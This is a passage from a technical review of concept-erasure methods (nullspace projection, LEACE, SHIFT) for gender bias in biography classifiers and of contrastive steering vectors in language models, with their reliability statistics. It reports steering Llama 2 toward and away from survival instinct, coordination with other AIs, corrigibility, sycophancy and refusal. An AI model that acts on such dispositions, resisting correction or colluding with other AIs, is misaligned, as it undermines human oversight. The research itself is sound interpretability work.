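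Classifiers trained on these biographies tend to recognize women more reliably than men in occupations where most people are women. If a classifier finds 90 percent of the female nurses but 70 percent of the male nurses, its gap for nurses is 0.20. Researchers combine the gaps for all occupations into one number by taking their root mean square. This combined gap is the outcome that erasure should reduce, ideally without lowering accuracy. The readout is how well a probe can predict gender from the activations.

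### Projecting out a probe's direction

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection. It starts with a vector x that represents a whole biography and repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from x, and scale its weights w to length one.
2. Ablate that direction, which turns x into x − (w·x)w and makes w·x zero for everyone.
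3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and stop when no probe does better than always guessing the more common gender.

Suppose x has only two numbers. The first is positive for nurses and negative for professors, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. If the probe uses only the second number, then w = (0, 1). The projection then moves both a female nurse at (1, 1) and a male nurse at (1, −3) to (1, 0), removing the information about gender without changing the information about occupation.

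One round is rarely enough in a real model, because many directions carry some information about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a word. After they removed ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", a linear classifier could still tell male-associated from female-associated words 80.7 percent of the time. Removing ten learned directions instead reduced the accuracy to 54.4 percent, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3 percent.

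For the biographies, they used vectors from BERT, an early language model. After 300 rounds, they retrained the final layer, which predicts the occupation. The gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

### When the probe mixes gender with occupation

The two-number example assumed that the probe uses only gender. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may also use occupation, even when gender alone would give perfect accuracy. The proof concerns probes trained to maximize the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

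The table shows four biographies in which gender is less obvious when the person has the more typical occupation. A probe with w = (0, 1) classifies everyone's gender correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally, with w = (1, 1)/√2, also does so, with a margin of about 1.41. Training therefore leads to the second probe, and the projection removes a mixture of gender and occupation.

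| Biography | Before (occupation, gender) | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Female professor | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

An occupation classifier that uses only the first number ignored gender before the edit and gave both nurses a score of 1. After the edit, it gives the female nurse 0 and the male nurse 2. The gender probe's score is now zero for everyone, so the edit appears to have removed gender completely, but it has made a fair classifier depend on gender.

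Retraining the classifier can't fully repair this, because the female nurse and the male professor are now at the same point. In another round, a new probe can still predict gender better than chance, because women have lower first numbers than men on average. Projecting out that probe's direction moves all four people to (0, 0), which deletes their occupations too.

Kumar and colleagues found both kinds of damage. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so using it could not help the classifiers in training, and removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for the removal, repeated projection eventually left the classifier doing no better than chance.

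Stopping the projections early did not avoid the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. When the projections first began to lower accuracy, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the edit. These experiments kept the task classifier fixed, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrained theirs, so the figures don't measure the harm in the biography experiment.

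### A single edit with an exact guarantee

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the difference between two groups' averages could hide gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the earlier method. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why the averages matter. They proved that these three statements are equivalent:

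- No linear predictor of gender has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average vector is the same for women and men.
- Every component of the vector has zero covariance with gender.

Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average score for women is its score at the women's average point. If men have the same average point, they get the same average score. With a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, replacing each group's scores with their average never raises the loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.

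LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors, among edits of the form Ax + b:

r(x) = x − W<sup>+</sup>PW(x − E[x])

The edit first subtracts the overall average, E[x], from x. W then rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that covaries with gender, and W<sup>+</sup> reverses the rescaling. Finally, the edit subtracts the result from the original x, which removes one direction if gender has two values.

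If the four biographies in the example are equally common, LEACE moves both nurses to (1, −1) and both professors to (−1, 1). It succeeds where the projection failed because it can subtract along a different direction from the one it measures. It measures the sum of the two numbers, as the slanted probe did, but changes only the second number, where the averages for women and men differ.

On the real biographies with BERT, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting therefore undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though LEACE is designed to prevent linear prediction of gender from the edited vectors.

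### What other classifiers can recover

Now suppose that occupation and gender are associated, so that 80 percent of women are nurses and 80 percent of men are professors. After LEACE, each vector in the example contains only one independent number:

| Biography | Share of people | Remaining number |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1.6 |
| Female professor | 10% | −1.6 |
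| Male professor | 40% | −0.4 |

The average is zero for both women and men, so the guarantee holds. Yet guessing "woman" whenever the number is positive is right 80 percent of the time, because the sign reveals the occupation. The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy, so it doesn't rule out such a cutoff. A nonlinear classifier could assign a gender to each of the four values and always be right.

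Ravfogel and colleagues found that a small neural network could still recover gender from their word embeddings 85.0 percent of the time after a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3 percent. A different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is poor evidence that the information is gone.

Gender can also remain linearly readable among people with the same occupation. In the table, any cutoff between 0.4 and 1.6 separates female from male nurses perfectly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute are associated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and within each task class while keeping the task linearly readable. If an edit hid gender within each occupation, any linear score would have the same average, a, for female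 and male nurses, and the same average, b, for female and male professors. The overall averages would be 0.8a + 0.2b for women and 0.2a + 0.8b for men, which differ by 0.6(a − b). Hiding gender overall requires these averages to be equal, so a = b, and then no linear score separates the average nurse from the average professor.

This probably explains much of what happened when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier. The gap compares women and men within an occupation, but LEACE equalizes their averages only across the whole population. Ravfogel and colleagues had foreseen this problem, so they trained each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. Their gap stayed at 0.095 after retraining, though the 300 projections also reduced accuracy more.

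He and colleagues tested the conflict on chest X-rays, where the goal was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost linear performance on detecting a collapsed lung, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as before. This version does not try to hide what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

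*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a related method that also keeps the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. This protects accuracy, but He and colleagues' proof implies that if gender and occupation are associated, the method must leave gender linearly readable within at least one occupation.

Nonlinear erasure can hide gender from more kinds of classifiers, but it still lowers occupation accuracy because gender and occupation are associated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) made the distributions of the vectors for women and men match more closely, instead of matching only their averages. In one version, keeping 200 dimensions of the biography vectors left gender accuracy at 56.8 percent and occupation accuracy at 68.5 percent. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy slightly,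 to 54.0 percent, and occupation accuracy much more, to 54.2 percent.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a better trade-off on the same data. They train an encoder to produce a vector independent of gender, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the new one and the gender label. If the new vector is fully independent of gender and the reconstruction is perfect, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from the new vector, and everything else is preserved. However, the proof assumes that everything else is independent of gender, and occupation is not. In their simulations, small departures from this assumption caused only small losses.

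### A person chooses what to remove

All these methods need examples labeled with gender, and they struggle more as gender and occupation become more closely associated. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested a different method, SHIFT, in the most extreme case, where the training data contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier could get every answer right on this data by using gender alone. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

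They built classifiers from two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, by averaging the activations at one layer over the whole biography and training a linear classifier on the result. They then applied SHIFT in four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the activations throughout the model into features, and estimate how much setting each feature to zero would affect the classifier's answers.
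2. Have a person inspect the influential features, using examples of text that activates them, and judge which are irrelevant to occupation.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data.

The researchers judged 55 of 67 influential features irrelevant in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. One feature they removed was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made the model more likely to predict words such as "husband". They kept one that was active on "RN" and "nurse".

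The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. The gender columns show how often the answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male, so the ideal is 50 percent. The worst-group columns give the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: occupation | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: occupation | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
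|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
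| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT nearly eliminated the use of gender in both models, while removing the same number of random features did almost nothing. Removing individual neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers chose them using labels that SHIFT did not have. The neurons that mattered most for gender also helped identify occupations. The keyword classifier used only a biography's similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma, it beat the version of SHIFT that skipped retraining, but someone had to supply words that describe the occupations.

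Retraining raised occupation accuracy on Gemma from 76.0 to 95.0 percent, about the same as training on balanced data. Gender still predicted every label perfectly in the retraining data, so the classifier could have gone back to using any gender information that was easy to find. After retraining, its answers matched gender only 52.4 percent of the time, which is good evidence that little easily usable gender information remained. However, Marks and colleagues did not report whether a separately trained nonlinear probe could recover gender.

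### Why SHIFT worked here

In Pythia, many of the influential features detected gendered pronouns or names. SHIFT could remove these features in the layers where they appeared, before the classifier averaged everything into one vector. The earlier methods edited a single vector for the whole biography, which already combined gender and occupation. SHIFT also relied on a person to judge that pronouns are irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, because this could not be learned from the training data.

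But if the bias comes mostly from particular words, deleting those words may work just as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* tested this on another model, using vectors from its embedding layer, which represents each token before context is processed. After gender-related tokens were removed from the biased data, a classifier reached 92.7 percent accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89 percent for one trained on unbiased data. The article argues that the task is therefore too simple to validate SHIFT. That seems a fair criticism of the evidence, since the experiment cannot show whether SHIFT would remove a concept that can't be identified from a short list of words. SHIFT still has one advantage, since a person inspecting the features might notice a bias that nobody had thought to look for.

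The result also depends on how well the autoencoder separates gender from occupation. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with specialized autoencoders and reported that they improved occupation accuracy by 1.7 percent and worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percent over general-purpose ones. The features were chosen automatically, using balanced data, so the experiment tested the autoencoders rather than a person's judgment. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the influential features in Gemma-2-2B with a regression-based method that needs less computation, and achieved comparable results.

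Attempts to turn SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders have gone less well. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a biased classifier, removes the features that contribute most to a gender probe, and scores the autoencoder by how much the classifier's occupation accuracy improves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this score fell during training for two of four autoencoders when ten features were removed, and that it also fell when 500 were removed. On artificial data with known features, scores from removing many features were negatively correlated with the autoencoders' true quality. A good score on the automatic test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has separated gender from occupation, though these findings don't undermine the accuracies that Marks and colleagues measured.

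Reducing a bias may not require a model to lose the concept behind it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) removed autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B, choosing them by their estimated effect on the model's output. This reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions, but the model could still recognize the demographic groups associated with names.

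## Steering vectors across many behaviors and inputs

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to strengthen a concept, whereas erasure removes the concept. A steering vector takes minutes to build, so researchers have tried steering on dozens of behaviors and thousands of inputs. These experiments are the best evidence of how often adding a single vector changes behavior as intended.

### Building a vector from paired answers

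The standard method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 Chat, a family of open language models, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They chose seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or change). For each, they collected multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which showed the behavior. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with the answers (A) yes and (B) no.

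The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question with the behavior's letter appended, here "A". Record the activations at that letter in one layer, h<sup>+</sup>.
2. Run it again with the other letter, and record h<sup>−</sup>.
3. Subtract the second from the first, and average over all N questions: v = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (h<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> − h<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>).
4. While the model writes a reply, add αv at the same layer to every token after the user's prompt.

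Both runs contain the same question, so subtracting one run's activations from the other's largely removes the question's topic and wording. But if the corrigible answer were always "A", the vector would also contain the difference between "A" and "B", so researchers usually shuffle which letter goes with the behavior.

Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer with α = 1 and α = −1 and chose the one with the largest effect. In the smaller of their two models, this was layer 13 of 32. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters. Each number is the probability the model gave to the answer that showed the behavior, averaged over 50 new questions.

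| Behavior | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six behaviors moved as intended in both directions. Sycophancy fell slightly whether the researchers added the vector or subtracted it.

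Building a vector from written replies involves more choices, because no single token contains the answer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers recording the activations just before the reply begins, recording them at its last token, or averaging them over all its tokens. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also varies the text, using the prompt, the reply, or both. Two vectors with the same name, such as "refusal", may therefore come from activations recorded on different text or at different tokens.

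### Too weak to matter, too strong to read

Suppose an activation has length 100, and a researcher adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to it. The sum has length √(100² + 20²) ≈ 102 and points 11 degrees away from the original activation. If the researcher makes the added vector five times as long, so that it matches the activation's length, the sum has length 141 and points 45 degrees away.

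| Length of added vector | Turn | New length | Original part after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1° | 100 | 100% |
| 20 | 11° | 102 | 98% |
| 100 | 45° | 141 | 71% |
| 200 | 63° | 224 | 45% |

The last column matters because models such as Llama and Qwen rescale each token's activations to a standard size before the next block processes them. A strong edit therefore also shrinks the rest of the activation, including the parts that represent the sentence's subject and grammar.

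A weak edit can change the output scores but not the reply. Suppose the unwanted answer scores 3 points higher than the wanted one, which gives the wanted answer a probability of 5 percent. Steering that narrows the gap to 2 points raises this probability to 12 percent, but a model that always picks the likelier answer still gives the unwanted one.

Panickssery and colleagues found that steering with larger multipliers made written replies worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so they limited the strength. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that a large shift produces activations that later layers never received in training. The damage can also build up over a long reply, because CAA applies the edit at every token and each new token depends on the earlier ones.

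*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compares strengths between models by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. In the example above, this ratio is 0.2 at first and 1 at five times the strength. Gangloff's usable range of 0.15 to 0.55 would turn the activation by about 9 to 29 degrees if the added vector were at right angles to it.

Raj then asked how strongly one can steer a model without making it worse at other things. He steered seven behaviors up and down in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for 56 cases in total. For each case, he chose the strength that changed the behavior most without lowering accuracy on three general tests by more than a set limit. If no strength met the limit, he left the model unsteered. He then tested the chosen strength on new questions.

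| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases steered at all | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

To pass, an edit had to change the behavior and keep the loss of accuracy within the limit. The behavioral effects were nearly the same on new questions as on those used for selection, with average gains in probability of 12.4 and 12.5 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Under the 1-point limit, nearly all the edits that failed did so because they lost too much accuracy.

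Some of those failures may be due to sampling noise. Raj required the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval to stay within the limit, and each test had only about 1,200 to 1,500 questions. If steering changed 5 percent of the answers, improving half of them and worsening the other half, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points. An edit that did no harm on average would then usually fail a 1-point limit.

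*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a fixed strength also doesn't account for how much of the behavior the activations already express. CAA adds the same amount of "refusal" whether the model was about to refuse a request or answer it. The edit described earlier would avoid this because its size varies to reach a chosen level.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of reliability in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, and 40 datasets, most with 1,000 questions about one trait or opinion. For each question, they calculated the gap between two output scores, that of the answer showing the behavior minus that of the other answer. They measured this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight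 line. The line's slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that each added unit of strength raises the gap by 2 points.

Steerability varied widely between behaviors and between inputs for the same behavior. On some inputs it was negative, meaning that adding the vector made the behavior less likely. Such inputs, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerable, made up almost half of several datasets.

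*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found similar results on 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. If the effects were normally distributed across inputs, a share of one third would mean that the average effect was only 0.43 standard deviations, and a share of 3 percent would mean that it was 1.9.

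These shares include very small shifts, and a shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer. If the intended answer leads by 4 points and steering reduces the lead to 3.5, the model still gives that answer. But a third is a lot for a method meant to control behavior, and a linear probe at the edited layer can't detect these shifts, because steering raises its score by the same amount on every input. Unlike the earlier edit that turned a concept on in the wrong messages, steering changes the concept equally on every input, but the effect on behavior varies.

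Part of the variation between inputs comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues built the vectors from examples in which "A" and "B" matched the behavior equally often. Still, one corrigibility dataset was easier to steer when the corrigible answer was "B", and a dataset on whether the model knows it is a language model was easier to steer toward "A". Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter wouldn't remove the letter bias, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. Similar differences appeared between "Yes" and "No". These factors explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

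Braun's results suggest that better training examples would not fix the problem. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs was almost identical to one built from 500. He also tried seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions to show or avoid the behavior and some with worked examples. None was clearly better than the others, and on average between 29 and 43 percent of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt.

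The vectors from different prompts often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Their results on individual inputs were much less similar, and for some pairs of vectors they were negatively correlated. So the choice of prompt seems to affect which inputs steering fails on more than how many.

How well steering works depends more on the behavior than on the model. Across datasets, steerability in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training data. Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors under new prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steering usually still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. Vectors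 transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback, because people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

### Predicting which behaviors will steer

A steering vector is an average, and an average describes its members well only if they are alike. Suppose four pairs of answers give these differences in a space of two dimensions:

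| Difference between the two answers | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.89 |
| (0, 1) | 0.89 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.45 |

The average is (0.3, 0.6), and the mean of the four cosines, called the directional agreement, is 0.67. It would be 1 if all the differences pointed the same way, and close to 0 if many of them pointed in unrelated directions.

The example also suggests how steering can move an input's activation the wrong way. Suppose that on a new question, the behavior corresponds to the direction (0.8, −0.6). Adding the average vector moves the activation by 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.12 along that direction, which is backward.

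Across the 36 datasets, Braun found that higher agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite effect. He also found that the individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, agreement equals the length of the average divided by that length, so these ratios correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

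Braun's other predictor is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. He measures this with d′, the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. Steering worked better on datasets with a higher d′. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a cutoff halfway between their averages misclassifies 2 percent of the activations when d′ is 4, and 31 percent when it is 1.

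He also looked for the directions that best separate the groups, and found some that left little or no overlap even in the datasets where steering worked worst. The model may represent those behaviors clearly along a direction that averaging doesn't find, but this result is weak evidence for that. He fitted each direction to 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions and measured the overlap on the same activations. With so many dimensions, some direction will almost always separate two groups of 500 perfectly, even if their labels are random.

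Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets, of which 26 covered personality traits and opinions, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖v‖² / (total variance of h<sup>+</sup> + total variance of h<sup>−</sup>)

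Unlike d′, it accounts for the spread in every direction, not only along the vector. The table gives its correlation with steerability, along with those of three other measures. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions can separate the two groups. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

| Measure | Range across six models | Adjusted for dataset | Adjusted for layer |
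|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all the models combined, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for about 58 percent of the variation. Researchers can calculate the ratio from the activations used to build the vector, before steering anything.

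Some of this relationship may only reflect the length of the steering vector. Differences that disagree partly cancel, so their average is shorter, and the same multiplier then adds less. In the example above, the vector is two thirds as long as it would be if all four differences agreed. Steerability is the effect per unit of the multiplier, so a shorter vector scores lower even if its direction is equally good. The numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio is the vector's squared length, so that ratio's link to steering may also partly reflect length. Braun's finding about inputs where steering moves behavior the wrong way is better evidence that direction matters, because making a vector longer shouldn't normally reverse its effect.

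Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations with a known true direction for the behavior. In this simulation, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the average matched the true direction. But the simulation assumes that such a direction exists. Behaviors that steer badly may have no single direction, as Braun suspects.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as competitors

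Panickssery and colleagues compared their vectors with system prompts, instructions that the model reads before the conversation and that can also change its behavior. On the multiple-choice questions, the vector alone increased four of the seven behaviors more than the prompt alone, and the prompt did better on the other three. Combining the two often worked well. For example, the vector raised the probability of answers showing a preference for immediate rewards from 0.49 to 0.66, the prompt raised it to 0.81, and both together raised it to 0.94.

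Steering compared less well on written replies. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen methods on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It used sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. A language model wrote the training examples and scored each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 separately on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was.

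The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A reply with a zero on any of them gets zero overall, so a vector that makes a model talk about the bridge while ignoring the question scores zero. The researchers chose each method's strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. The only activation method competitive with them was one Wu and colleagues introduced, which trains a vector to detect a concept and steer toward it at the same time. Sparse autoencoder features steered worse than even the simple difference between average activations. Yet that difference was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that detected a concept accurately did not necessarily steer well.

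The autoencoders' poor result was partly due to the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output. Few features did both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' scores on the larger model. With these features, the autoencoders beat every other activation method at one layer and reached 91 percent of the best method's score at another. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, also chose a separate strength for each feature, because features differ in how much steering they need.

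Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They took replies written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, ran the same words through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token. The instruction changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas CAA changes them equally at every token.

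They therefore let the steering strength depend on the token. Their edit replaces a token's activation h with h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z. They train w, b and the vector z so that the edit imitates successful prompts. When w·h + b is negative, the edit leaves h unchanged. The method outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favorably with prompting on AxBench.

Trained edits have also come close to fine-tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an adapter that shifts activations scored 0.867 out of 2 on AxBench with the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.914 for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. The difference was small but statistically significant over the 500 concepts. Training the adapter at a higher learning rate raised its steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but made it worse at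 detecting concepts, lowering its area under the curve from 0.607 to 0.571 (chance is 0.5).

Even prompts of about 93 tokens, which scored among the best, reached only 1.079 on the larger model in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), little more than half of the maximum. The ranking may also depend on what AxBench tests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes the benchmark because its concepts are often very fine-grained and its instructions weren't written to test them. A method could be good at making a model mention a bridge but not at making it more honest, or the reverse.

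### When the test score is itself a surrogate

Most of the evidence on reliability comes from multiple-choice questions, where the measure is the probability a model gives to an answer letter. Chatbot users care about what the model writes, so this probability is only a proxy. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well it reflects what the model writes.

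They first tested whether a vector steers the model toward an answer's meaning or its letter. They used descriptions of behavior that people had labelled as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the vectors with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed the letters' meanings for the test. If a vector built to favor "expected" captures the meaning, it should favor whichever letter now stands for "expected", but if it captures the letter, it will still favor C.

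The table shows how far steering moved model preferences in each sense, averaged over four models. The shift is measured as the change in log-likelihood beyond the effect of random vectors.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Toward the original letter | Toward the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
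| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vectors mostly encoded the answer letters. They appeared to work very well with the original letters, but in two of the five rearrangements they moved the model away from the intended meaning, and in a third they had almost no effect on the meaning of its answers. When Gao and colleagues recorded the activations before the model had seen the answer options, the effect on the letters nearly vanished.

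The researchers found the directions to which the letters' scores were most sensitive, and split each vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The part along those directions had 15 percent of the vector's squared length but produced 96 percent of the effect on the letters, while the remainder produced 1 percent.

The results of this experiment may not hold for every steering vector. Gao and colleagues kept the letters fixed while building their vectors, but Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters, which should cancel much of the difference between them. The main experiment also edited the models about three quarters of the way through, later than CAA usually does. At half depth, the vectors followed meaning slightly more than letters. On a different dataset, of actions labelled bad, acceptable or good, they followed meaning more in all five rearrangements. That experiment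 used middle layers, so the result may be due to the layer, the dataset or both.

The second experiment compared multiple-choice scores with written replies. Gao and colleagues applied the published CAA vectors to the two Llama 2 models that Panickssery and colleagues had used. Three language models scored 918 replies, and their scores on a subset of 180 correlated at 0.93 with human readers' scores.

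| Behavior | Effect on multiple choice | Effect on written replies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increase | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | Large increase | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The two columns use different scales, so only their directions are comparable. A researcher relying only on multiple-choice scores would have kept the refusal vector, which did not make the models refuse more in writing, and discarded the sycophancy vector, which worked. Panickssery and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when their sycophancy vector slightly lowered the larger model's multiple-choice score but made its written replies more sycophantic, as rated by GPT-4.

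Raj's results on written replies agree about sycophancy and refusal. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered score. The hallucination results were different, with the score rising from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he added or subtracted the vector. He used only 24 prompts per behavior and didn't check the judge's scores against human readers' scores, so the hallucination result needs repeating.

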